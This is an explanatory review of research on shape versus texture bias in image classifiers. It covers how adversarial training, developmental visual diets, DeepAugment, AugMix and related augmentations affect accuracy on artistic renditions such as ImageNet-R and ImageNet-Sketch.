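$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\Delta\in\mathcal{P}} L(\theta,x+\Delta,y)\right]$$

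The set P limits the size of the perturbation. Chen and colleagues limited the square root of the summed squared pixel changes to 3, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224-pixel-wide colour image, would change each value by about 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Three designs trained this way had a stronger shape bias than standard copies. It rose from 26% to 65% for AlexNet, from 25% to 66% for GoogLeNet and from 22% to 70% for ResNet-50. Accuracy on photographs fell sharply, from 76.1% to 57.9% for ResNet-50.

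Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, found the same shift towards shape in more networks, and it grew with the size of the perturbation allowed in training. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 44% of the cue-conflict images by shape, compared with 17% for the standard one. For a small transformer, the figure rose from 26% to 47%. These are percentages of all the images, so the higher shape bias isn't just the result of fewer texture answers.

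The usual explanation involves spatial frequency. An image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). Textures such as fur and gravel consist largely of fine patterns, while an object's overall shape depends on broad ones. Small perturbations can easily disrupt the fine patterns, so a network that has to withstand such perturbations learns to rely on the broad patterns instead.

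Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks worse at using fine detail without making them much better at using coarse structure alone. On images with only the fine patterns left, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 34% to 26% and a small transformer's from 70% to 37%. On images with only the broad patterns left, ResNet-50's accuracy barely rose, from 39% to 40%, and the transformer's fell from 47% to 40%.

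To investigate how adversarial training increases shape bias, Chen and colleagues measured how much neighbouring numbers in a filter differ, since a smooth filter averages out pixel-level noise. Adversarial training reduced this roughness by about 40% in AlexNet and GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50, whose shape bias had increased the most, the first-layer filters looked smoother, but average roughness rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0. Smoother filters therefore can't be the whole explanation.

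Adversarial training has had mixed effects on how well classifiers recognise images without texture. Chen and colleagues took photographs that both a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had classified correctly, and converted them to pure black and white. The standard model still recognised 17% of them and the adversarially trained one 54%. Kihara and colleagues used a different conversion on all of ImageNet's validation photographs and tested a smaller ResNet. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy from 41% to 30%. It also lowered accuracy on edge drawings from 11% to 4%, perhaps because thin lines are themselves fine detail.

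Kim and colleagues found no such shift after adversarial training when they tested shape and texture with separate images. They also found that shape bias can rise without any new learning. As they reduced the precision of the numbers stored in trained ResNets, down to 2 bits each, the cue-conflict shape bias increased while the networks got worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

### Imitating a child's developing sight

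Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) simulated the development of human sight when training networks. They fitted curves to measurements of it from birth to age 25 and altered the training images to match the network's simulated age.

The schedule has three parts. Blur starts strong and fades as visual acuity improves. Colour begins as grey and gradually returns. For contrast, the procedure splits each image into its wave patterns and deletes those whose power falls below a threshold. At age t in months, the threshold is

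$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

where P_max is the power of the strongest pattern in the image and C_t is contrast sensitivity, scaled from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set the starting threshold and how fast it falls. In the version that Lu and colleagues call balanced, β is 0.0001, so at zero sensitivity the procedure deletes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power.

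In the balanced version, the simulated age advances two months with each pass through the training images, so it reaches 25 years after 150 of the 300 passes. A second version advances one month per pass, which prolongs the period of poor sight, and a third advances four months.

On ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, a normally trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34. The fastest schedule raised it to 0.70, the balanced one to 0.83 and the slowest to 0.90. The fastest schedule also raised accuracy on photographs from 63.0% to 65.0%, while the balanced one lowered it by 4.3 points. The shape-bias scores are medians over the 16 categories, and the normally trained network had also trained without very small crops, so its 0.34 isn't directly comparable with ResNet-50's usual 22%.

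Lu and colleagues then trained networks with only some parts of the schedule. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, while blur alone gave 0.41. They trained only one network per condition, but the difference is large. The weak effect of blur agrees with Hermann and Kornblith's result and suggests that removing fine detail isn't enough by itself. Lu and colleagues argue that the strong patterns in an image carry most of an object's structure, while the weak ones, even the broad ones, are mostly texture.

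The order of the simulated ages also mattered. When the network trained on the same mix of clear and degraded images in random order, its shape bias stayed lower after the early part of training. This result is well controlled because only the order changed.

The team had chosen its three schedules partly by their cue-conflict scores on a smaller dataset, which slightly inflates those scores. A separate test used scenes whose parts form a hidden shape, such as village buildings that together outline a cat. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the slowest schedule recognised 36.2% of the hidden shapes, against 8.7% for the standard network and 14.3% for one trained on style-transferred images. Blurring such a scene tends to make the hidden shape easier to see, so training on degraded images may prepare a network unusually well for this test. Lu and colleagues did not test the networks on ImageNet-R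 or ImageNet-Sketch.

### Learning from another network's answers

Kihara and colleagues used ImageNet-Sketch to test a ResNet-34 trained partly to imitate another network. That teacher network had learned from event-camera recordings of the same photographs displayed on a monitor.

The table compares this method with several others on the same design.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy on photographs |
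|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.2% | 23.7% | 73.9% |
| Noise | 25.8% | 25.4% | 74.4% |
| Labels and an edge-map teacher | 27.0% | 27.9% | 71.1% |
| Labels and an event-camera teacher | 37.5% | 28.1% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 42.8% | 30.8% | 72.2% |
| Event-camera teacher only | 48.7% | 24.5% | 53.5% |
| Adversarial | 57.2% | 21.3% | 66.0% |

The two teachers used alongside labels give the cleanest comparison, because their students were trained with the same recipe. The event-camera teacher's students had a much higher shape bias than the edge-map teacher's, but nearly the same accuracy on sketches. With a longer and stronger training recipe, the event-camera method's advantage over standard training in sketch accuracy shrank from 4.4 points to 2.0.

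Copying a teacher doesn't seem to affect shape bias by itself. A student that copied an ordinary ResNet-34 had a shape bias of 21.4%, about the same as with standard training. But that student was trained with a lower learning rate than the one with the event-camera teacher, and Hermann and Kornblith had found that lower learning rates reduce shape bias.

The noise and adversarial rows are less well controlled. Both networks trained with learning rates and other settings that differed from the standard network's. The adversarial network also made fewer than half as many passes through the images and used less of the usual augmentation. Its low score on sketches is in line with its lower accuracy in general. For both the adversarial and the standard network, accuracy on sketches was about 32% of accuracy on photographs, although their shape biases differed by a factor of nearly three.

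## How does DeepAugment work, and how much does it help on renditions?

DeepAugment is a data augmentation method that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in the same paper as ImageNet-R. It passes each training photograph through a neural network whose weights have been deliberately altered, and the classifier then trains on both the distorted pictures and the originals. Unlike Stylized-ImageNet, DeepAugment uses no paintings, so training on imitation art can't explain any improvement on renditions.

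### The algorithm

DeepAugment needs an image-to-image network, which takes in one picture and returns another. Hendrycks and colleagues used two such networks. EDSR is a super-resolution network, which enlarges and sharpens a small picture. CAE is an autoencoder that compresses a picture into a compact code and then rebuilds it. With their trained weights unchanged, both return a picture close to the original.

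Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, gives pseudocode that amounts to five steps:

1. Load the network's trained weights.
2. Choose a random set of weight distortions and apply them. The options include negating weights, setting them to zero, and flipping or transposing filters.
3. Take a training image and choose a random set of distortions for the activations, the values that pass from layer to layer. The options include setting random values to zero (dropout), reversing the sign of random values, flipping the values and applying an extra mathematical function to them.
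4. Pass the image through the network, apply the activation distortions between its layers, and save the output.
5. Before the next image, return to step 1 with a probability of 5%. Otherwise keep the same weights and return to step 3.

The 5% rate is arbitrary. At that rate, each set of disturbed weights lasts 20 images on average, so one pass through ImageNet's training images uses about 64,000 sets. The activation distortions change with every image.

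Hendrycks and colleagues ran the procedure once with EDSR and once with CAE. The classifier therefore trained on the original and two distorted copies of every photograph, about 3.8 million images in all. They made the copies in advance, so the classifier saw the same two in every pass.

### What happens to a photograph

For example, DeepAugment might pass a photograph of a grey elephant on dry grass through CAE after negating some of its filters, including one that responds to vertical edges, and setting others to zero. In a simplified version with a single row of pixels, the edge filter has the weights −1, 0 and 1. If a row that crosses the edge of the elephant's leg has the values 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, the filter's outputs at the four inner pixels are 0, 6, 6, 0, and negation changes them to 0, −6, −6, 0. The edge stays in the same place, but its sign changes, so the later layers may produce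 a dark line instead of a light one. A filter set to zero produces no response, so its contribution to the picture, such as part of the colour of the grass, disappears.

Dropout might then leave speckles. The saved picture could be a purple elephant with mottled skin on blue grass, still labelled "elephant". EDSR produces another version with different colours and patterns.

The elephant's outline tends to survive because both networks are convolutional. A change to a filter has the same effect everywhere in the picture, and each output value depends mostly on nearby pixels. These steps would not normally move a leg or a trunk to another part of the picture, although flipping a map could mirror its contents. Colours and surface patterns change more easily, because a pixel's colour depends on the exact balance of the red, green and blue outputs, and fine patterns depend on many maps adding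 up correctly.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the distorted images as semantically consistent, meaning they still show the same object, but they support this with examples rather than a measurement. A strong distortion can presumably blur or break contours as well as change texture.

### Comparison with style transfer and AugMix

Like style transfer, DeepAugment alters a photograph inside a network, but it makes random changes at several depths instead of matching the feature maps to a particular painting. Its disadvantage is that someone has to design suitable distortions for each image-to-image network, as *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) points out.

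AugMix needs no image-to-image network. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, built it from ordinary image operations, such as rotating, shifting and posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels. The program makes three altered copies of a photograph, each with a random chain of one to three operations. It then blends the copies with each other and with the original. If x is the photograph and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the chains, the result is

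$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

The weights w are random and add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. If m is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original photograph makes up 40% of the final image, and the three altered copies make up 30%, 18% and 12%. An elephant would look like several faint elephants laid over one another. Much of its skin texture would still be visible, because AugMix preserves much of an image's local statistics.

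AugMix also changes the training objective. The classifier gets the original photograph and two different mixtures of it, and training penalises differences between its three answers. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities it gives to the classes for the three images, and M is their average, the loss is

$$\ell(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\big(KL[p_0\|M]+KL[p_1\|M]+KL[p_2\|M]\big)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for getting the label y wrong. KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, so the second term is zero if the classifier gives the same probabilities all three times. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term.

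### Noise2Net

Hendrycks and colleagues also made a version of DeepAugment called Noise2Net, whose image-to-image network has random weights and no training. It consists of four blocks, and each one computes

$$\text{block}(x)=x+\varepsilon f(x)$$

Here f is a small stack of convolutions with random weights, and ε is a random number between 0.375 and 0.75 that sets the strength of the distortion. If a pixel has the value 0.6 and f gives −0.4 for it, then with ε = 0.5 the new value is 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.4. The object usually stays recognisable because each block adds its distortion to the picture instead of replacing the picture.

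Noise2Net draws new random weights for every batch of training images. An ordinary convolution would apply the same filters to the whole batch, so Noise2Net uses grouped convolutions. It stacks the channels of all the images into one input, so five colour images with three channels each become a single input with 15 channels. The grouped convolution divides these channels into five groups, one per image, and applies different filters to each group, so every image gets its own distortion in a single pass. This is fast enough to run during training, and the classifier gets a new version of each photograph every time.

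### Results on renditions and corruptions

The table gives error rates in per cent, the gap in percentage points, and the mCE on ImageNet-C where Hendrycks and colleagues report it. The first eight rows are for ResNet-50, and the last two are for ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network.

| Training | ImageNet-200 error | ImageNet-R error | Gap | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 | 76.7 |
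| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 51.8 | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment, EDSR only | 7.9 | 60.3 | 52.4 | 64.0 |
| DeepAugment, CAE only | 7.6 | 58.5 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| DeepAugment, EDSR and CAE | 7.5 | 57.8 | 50.3 | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment, Noise2Net only | 7.2 | 57.6 | 50.4 | – |
| DeepAugment, all three | 7.4 | 56.0 | 48.6 | – |
| DeepAugment (EDSR and CAE) with AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 | 53.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, standard | 6.2 | 57.5 | 51.3 | 66.7 |
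| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment with AugMix | 6.1 | 47.9 | 41.8 | 44.5 |

The published gap for the EDSR version is 55.1 points, but its two error rates give 60.3 − 7.9 = 52.4. Training on EDSR's images therefore narrowed the gap by 3.6 points, rather than the less than one point implied by the published figure.

The usual form of DeepAugment, with EDSR and CAE, lowers ResNet-50's error on renditions by 6.1 points without making it worse on photographs. Painting-style transfer does almost as well on renditions, with an error of 58.5%. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment raises the improvement to 10.7 points, or about 3,200 more correct answers on ImageNet-R's 30,000 images, though the network still misclassifies more than half of the images.

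AugMix and DeepAugment seem to correct largely different mistakes. Separately they lower the error on renditions by 5.0 and 6.1 points, and together by 10.7, which is nearly the sum. The two versions of DeepAugment, EDSR and CAE, overlap much more. They lower the error by 3.6 and 5.4 points separately, but by only 6.1 together. Adding Noise2Net, a third source of random distortions, to that pair lowers the error by another 1.8 points. Adding AugMix instead lowers it by 4.6, perhaps because AugMix brings changes of geometry and a new training objective.

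The results on corruptions also suggest that the two methods complement each other. DeepAugment is much better against the three kinds of noise in ImageNet-C, with corruption errors of 47 to 50, compared with 66 to 68 for AugMix. AugMix is better against zoom blur (64, compared with 76 for DeepAugment) and motion blur (59, compared with 65). Together they reach an mCE of 53.6, well below either method alone.

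Success on corruptions doesn't guarantee success on renditions, even within DeepAugment. Training on EDSR's images helps more than training on CAE's on ImageNet-C, but less on ImageNet-R. Part of EDSR's advantage comes from pixelation, where the corruption error is 46 with its images and 63 with CAE's. EDSR is a super-resolution network, so what it does is close to sharpening pixelated pictures, which has little to do with recognising a tattoo or a toy.

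Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their augmentation outperforms a model trained on 1,000 times more labelled data. It does on ImageNet-C, where ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix has an mCE of 44.5, against 51.7 for the same network pretrained on about a billion Instagram images. But the pretrained network does far better on renditions.

### Do the trained weights matter?

Noise2Net has an error of 57.6% on renditions, compared with 57.8% for EDSR and CAE together. The difference is too small to mean much, since each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points from chance alone. But Noise2Net is untrained and does about as well as the two trained networks combined, so training doesn't seem necessary for producing useful distortions. In EDSR and CAE, training may mainly keep the picture recognisable, which Noise2Net does by adding the distortion to the original.

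Trained weights may still help against corruptions. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports an mCE of 71.6 for Noise2Net and 65.4 for EDSR, against 78.2 for standard training. EDSR therefore does better than Noise2Net on corruptions, though it does worse on renditions. The paper's scores run slightly higher than those in the table above, so they are safe to compare only with each other.

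Neither result isolates the effect of training the image-to-image network. Noise2Net has a different design from EDSR, and it makes new distortions throughout the classifier's training, while EDSR's are fixed in advance. A cleaner test would compare Noise2Net with a trained network of the same design, with both generating new distortions at the same rate.

*Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024), a paper on recognising spacecraft, used the CAE version of DeepAugment alongside a simpler method called RandConv. RandConv applies one random filter between 1 and 7 pixels wide and blends the result with the original image.

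*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) also uses random filters, and it gives better evidence that DeepAugment's trained networks are unnecessary for renditions. It combines three families of random changes, which filter the image, shift its pixels along smooth random curves, and remap its colours. The filtering step adds a randomly filtered copy to the original image, so it resembles a single block of Noise2Net. PRIME then blends several altered copies with the original, as AugMix does.

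A ResNet-50 trained with PRIME classifies 42.2% of ImageNet-R correctly, the same as with DeepAugment. Its mCE is 57.5, compared with 60.4 for DeepAugment, and adding DeepAugment to PRIME lowers it to 51.3. PRIME is also easier to use because it doesn't require training or running an image-to-image network beforehand. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, training with it took 1.27 times as long as standard training. Modas and colleagues argue that DeepAugment's complexity also makes it hard to tell which of its parts matter.

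Their analysis may explain why PRIME's advantage on corruptions doesn't carry over to renditions. Blending altered copies of an image can accidentally reproduce the corruptions in ImageNet-C. A photograph blended with shifted and sheared copies of itself, for example, looks blurred, so AugMix's mixing step partly restores the blur that Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues had deliberately left out. Modas and colleagues made 100 augmented versions of each of 1,000 photographs and used a separate network to find the version most similar to each test corruption. On average, PRIME's closest version was less than half as far from the corruption as AugMix's. Some of the improvement on ImageNet-C may therefore come from training on images that resemble the test corruptions, which would help little with a cartoon.

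### Later augmentations

Published scores often come from different test programs, and small differences in how these resize or load images can change the result. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* avoids this by testing all its ResNet-50s the same way. None of the classifiers had trained on images outside ImageNet, although DeepAugment uses pretrained image-to-image networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the most relevant methods.

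| Training | Photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 36.2 | 24.1 |
| PixMix, 90 passes | 77.4 | 39.9 | 28.6 |
| PixMix, 180 passes | 78.1 | 40.3 | 29.2 |
| Modern training recipe (A1H) | 80.1 | 41.0 | 29.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 41.0 | 28.5 |
| PRIME | 76.9 | 42.2 | 29.8 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 42.2 | 29.5 |
| NoisyMix | 77.1 | 45.8 | 31.2 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 46.8 | 32.6 |

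DeepAugment with AugMix has the highest accuracy of the augmentation methods compared, on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The modern recipe gains about four points on ordinary photographs but does no better than AugMix on ImageNet-R, so techniques that improve accuracy on photographs don't necessarily help as much with renditions.

DeepAugment and AugMix almost certainly help with kinds of renditions other than the drawings that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share. Those drawings make up at most about a third of ImageNet-R, so accuracy on them would have had to rise by more than 30 points to account for the whole 10.6-point gain on that test. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose by only 8.5 points, though the comparison is rough because ImageNet-Sketch has more classes.

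PixMix varies training photographs by mixing in fractals and feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular parts of a network. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations. The program mixes a photograph up to four times, each time with one of these pictures or an altered copy of the photograph itself, by adding or multiplying pixel values. None of the added pictures belongs to an ImageNet class, so the photograph keeps its label.

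In the PixMix paper's tests, PixMix lowered the error on ImageNet-R from 63.8% to 60.1% and the mCE from 78.2 to 65.8. It also lowered the error on ordinary photographs from 23.9% to 22.6%. With fractals alone, the error on renditions was 60.6%, so the feature visualisations added little there.

Some other augmentations made classifiers worse at recognising renditions. Cutout, which masks part of an image, raised the error on ImageNet-R to 64.8%, and CutMix, which pastes in a piece of another photograph, raised it to 66.5%, although both improved accuracy on ordinary photographs. Cutout and CutMix leave the visible surfaces unchanged, while DeepAugment, PRIME and PixMix alter colours and patterns across the picture. Adding variety to the training images is therefore not enough to improve accuracy on renditions.

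Longer training could also account for some of the improvements, because augmented networks often train for more passes than the standard one. But doubling PixMix's training from 90 to 180 passes raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by only 0.4 points.

AugMix's consistency loss may matter more. When Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues trained AugMix without this loss to save memory, it lowered the error on renditions by only 2.1 points, compared with 5.0 in the original ImageNet-R tests. The training schedules may also have differed, so the loss may not explain the whole difference. NoisyMix, which combines augmentation with injected noise, also trains the network to give consistent answers, so the two best methods in the table both reward agreement between different versions of an image. Part of their success may come from this objective rather than from the altered images.

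These methods are still standard points of comparison. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) studies how training affects a network's ability to detect images that belong to none of its classes, which is a different task from classifying renditions. It includes DeepAugment, AugMix, NoisyMix, PRIME and PixMix.

*Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) also suggests that the variety of distortions matters. It tested style transfer with ResNet-18 networks on segmentation, the task of marking out regions of an image. Style transfer with 15 styles improved the results about as much as random changes of brightness, saturation, hue and contrast. Using a much larger pool of styles helped more than repainting each image several times in the same few styles. ImageNet-R scores might not follow the same pattern, because segmentation is a different task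 and the target images were not artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

Image generators can now produce renditions directly. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) tested such images as training data on DomainNet, a collection of 345 classes in six styles. The classifiers started with only 20 photographs per class, and diffusion models generated more training images from prompts naming a style and a class, such as a painting of a dog. Accuracy improved considerably on clip art, paintings and sketches, but only a little on quickdraw, which consists of very simple line drawings.

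The paper suggests that the diffusion model had already learned more about clip art, paintings and sketches, and that quickdraw was too different from the images it could generate. The classifier trained on only 20 real photographs per class, but it also benefited from the much larger collection of images used to train the generator. The result therefore isn't comparable with DeepAugment's, and it doesn't show how well a classifier trained only on photographs can recognize renditions.

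## Do failures on renditions come from reliance on texture?

DeepAugment and AugMix reduce ResNet-50's errors on renditions, and both change the surface appearance of the training photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as support for the texture account. Their argument rests on four observations:

1. Renditions have different textures from photographs.
2. Standard networks do badly on renditions.
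3. Augmentations such as style transfer and DeepAugment often distort the textures in the training photographs.
4. Networks trained with these augmentations do better on renditions.

"The Many Faces of Robustness" concludes that texture bias contributes to the failures and that augmentation helps by reducing it. The claim about how augmentation helps is an inference, because the paper doesn't measure how much its networks used texture before or after augmentation. The augmentations also change colour, contrast and sharpness, and sometimes the outline, so any of these changes could explain the improvement.

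Larger networks also do better on ImageNet-R, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that greater size reduces texture bias too. The better scores are the only evidence for that reduction, so they can't also be evidence that reducing texture bias improves accuracy.

### Rival explanations

Alternatively, augmentation may help because a network trained on many different distortions of each photograph learns features that survive all sorts of changes, whether or not those features describe shape. Mummadi and colleagues reached this conclusion about image corruptions.

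The failures could also come from lack of exposure, since a network trained only on photographs has had no chance to learn what a drawn elephant looks like. This explanation partly overlaps with the texture account, because training on drawings also teaches a network to recognise elephants without skin texture. But if lack of exposure is the main cause, training on a fairly small number of drawings should restore most of the lost accuracy, and training on distorted photographs should help much less.

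Renditions also change colour, proportion and the amount of detail, often together. *COCO-O* (2023), a test set for systems that locate objects in pictures, ranks six kinds of image from most to least detailed: photographs taken in bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Colour, texture and shape detail all tend to decrease along this list. If a system did steadily worse from paintings to sketches, the ranking alone wouldn't be enough to identify which loss caused the decline.

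ImageNet-R is even less suited to separating these causes, because it does not label its images by style. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) points this out and introduces ImageNet-D, which sorts images from the DomainNet collection by style. Models' error rates on ImageNet-R correlated above 0.8 with their error rates on every ImageNet-D style except real photographs, where the correlation was almost zero.

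The styles range from paintings, which may keep much of an object's colour and surface, to quickdraw pictures made of a few strokes. Models that do well on one style tend to do well on the others, and this ability seems distinct from skill with photographs. Less reliance on texture could produce this pattern, but so could more varied training or exposure to renditions.

### Model size, attention and adversarial training

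Hendrycks and colleagues tested several other changes to the network or its training. The table gives error rates in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

| Network | ImageNet-200 error | ImageNet-R error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 with speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-50 with style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
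| ResNet-50 with self-attention (CBAM) | 7.0 | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.1 | 60.7 | 53.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |
| ResNet-152 with self-attention (SE) | 6.6 | 60.0 | 53.4 |

Style transfer and a deeper network lower the error rate on renditions by nearly the same amount. ResNet-50 trained with style transfer misclassifies 58.5% of them, and ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many weights, misclassifies 58.7%. Only style transfer directly targets texture. ResNet-152 might also rely less on texture, but Geirhos and colleagues found that a very deep network still had a texture bias. A cautious reading is that a network can improve by about five percentage points on renditions without any training aimed at texture.

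The self-attention results fit poorly with a broader version of the account, in which networks fail because they don't combine information from distant parts of an object. Hendrycks and colleagues tested two add-ons, CBAM and SE, which they describe as helping a network learn such long-range relationships. CBAM lowered ResNet-50's error on photographs slightly more than its error on renditions, so the gap widened by 0.2 points. SE made three larger networks better on photographs and worse on renditions, by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

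These add-ons are a weak test of global shape, though. SE averages each feature map over the whole image and uses the averages to strengthen some maps and weaken others. The averages show how strongly a pattern occurs but not where, so they contain little information about how an object's parts fit together.

Adversarial training has the smallest gap in the table but the highest error on renditions, so the gap alone is misleading. The high error may be due more to this particular network than to adversarial training. Hendrycks and colleagues used a network trained against perturbations of up to 4/255 per colour value, and it classified 53.8% of ImageNet's photographs correctly. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* includes a ResNet-50 trained against perturbations of the same size that reached 63.9% on photographs. It classified 38.9% of ImageNet-R correctly, compared with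 31.4% for the network in the table and 36.2% for a standard one. Adversarial training can therefore help a little with renditions if it lowers general accuracy less.

### More shape answers, less robustness

To test whether a shift towards shape causes an improvement, researchers need to produce the shift in more than one way. Mummadi and colleagues used edge maps, which raised the shape bias of their ResNet-18 without making it more robust to corruptions. They repeated the experiment with other networks. Each cell in the table gives the number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images, followed by accuracy on corrupted images.

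| Training images | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 65; 58.0% | 55; 62.7% | 90; 56.5% |
| Repainted photographs | 141; 78.2% | 154; 80.3% | 189; 72.2% |
| Edge maps | 164; 52.2% | 167; 60.2% | 160; 56.0% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 209; 72.3% | 219; 77.7% | 212; 69.0% |

The MobileNetV2 column shows that edge maps did not always produce more shape answers than repainting. But in every column, the network trained on edge maps and then on repainted photographs gave the most shape answers and was less robust than the one trained on repainted photographs without edge maps. With 200 classes instead of 20, starting with edge maps likewise raised the number of shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880 and lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 52.4% to 47.7%.

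The result on corruptions therefore holds well beyond one network, but it is weaker evidence about renditions. Noise and blur can damage contours, so a network that depends on contours may do badly on corrupted photographs. That explanation does not apply to a clean line drawing, which has clear contours and little else.

Mummadi and colleagues ran one test that comes closer to drawings, measuring how well their networks classified edge maps of the validation photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on photographs got 18.5% of them right. One trained on edge maps got 77.9%, which is unsurprising given its training. The 48.6% scored by the network trained on repainted photographs is more interesting, because that network had never trained on an edge map. DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 improved by similar amounts.

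Repainting therefore helps a network recognise both outlines and noisy photographs. But these outlines are traced from real photographs, so they lack the exaggeration and simplification of hand drawings.

### Shape bias in 48 networks

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* allows a wider comparison because it measures the shape bias of 48 ResNet-50s and the accuracy of each on several groups of tests.

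On ordinary photographs, networks with more shape bias did worse. On a group of tests labelled "concepts", there was a moderate positive link between shape bias and accuracy among networks without adversarial training. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy rose with shape bias until shape bias reached about 50%, then fell.

The "concepts" score is an average of three tests: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet. Including Stylized-ImageNet inflates the score's link with shape bias, because its images resemble the cue-conflict images used to measure that bias. Networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet also have a large advantage on this test. The one trained only on its repainted images gets 90.9% right, compared with 37.1% for the standard network.

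The appendix lists the scores separately. The table gives percentages for six of the networks.

| Training | Shape bias | Photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern recipe (TorchVision V2) | 17 | 80.3 | 41.6 | 28.4 |
| Standard | 21 | 76.2 | 36.2 | 24.1 |
| NoisyMix | 32 | 77.1 | 45.8 | 31.2 |
| Noise | 51 | 67.2 | 36.6 | 20.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 52 | 75.8 | 46.8 | 32.6 |
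| Stylized-ImageNet only | 81 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 30.1 |

The network trained on noise and the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix have almost the same shape bias, but their accuracy differs by 10 points on ImageNet-R and nearly 13 on ImageNet-Sketch. The network trained with the modern recipe has the lowest shape bias in the table, yet it beats the standard network by more than four points on both sets. A higher shape bias is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for better accuracy on renditions.

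It may still be a useful clue when the networks are more alike. Twelve of the 48 networks used augmentations other than adversarial training or Stylized-ImageNet. Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a network's rank for shape bias and its rank for accuracy, and there are n networks, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

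with a small correction for ties. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. For the twelve augmented networks, the appendix's figures give a correlation of 0.58 between shape bias and accuracy on ImageNet-R, and 0.46 for ImageNet-Sketch. Most of the disagreement comes from the network trained on noise, which ranks second for shape bias and last for accuracy on both sets. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.96 and 0.80.

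A correlation of 0.96 is hard to dismiss, although eleven networks is a small sample and dropping the one network that doesn't fit favours the hypothesis. Augmentations that alter colours and patterns more strongly seem to raise both shape bias and accuracy on renditions. Reduced reliance on texture may cause the improvement in accuracy, but strong, varied distortions could also produce the two effects separately.

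Among adversarially trained networks, less reliance on texture does not always mean fewer failures on renditions. The networks here differ only in the size of the perturbations they were trained against, given in units of 1/255. The other figures are percentages.

| Perturbation size | Shape bias | Photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 75.8 | 35.8 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 73.7 | 39.4 | 24.7 |
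| 1 | 45 | 72.0 | 41.0 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 54 | 69.1 | 39.3 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 62 | 63.9 | 38.9 | 21.9 |
| 8 | 72 | 54.5 | 34.8 | 18.6 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-R rises by about five points as shape bias goes from 21% to 45%, even though accuracy on photographs falls. Above 45%, the general loss of accuracy outweighs any gain. On ImageNet-Sketch the best improvement is only 1.2 points. If the failures came from reliance on texture, we would expect the larger improvement on ImageNet-Sketch, because line drawings keep the least texture. One possible reason for the smaller improvement is that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail, including thin lines.

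A high shape bias doesn't have to mean that a network has learned to recognise whole objects. Chen and colleagues examined individual neurons in adversarially trained networks and found that most detected simple, low-level features and were not specialised for either shape or texture.

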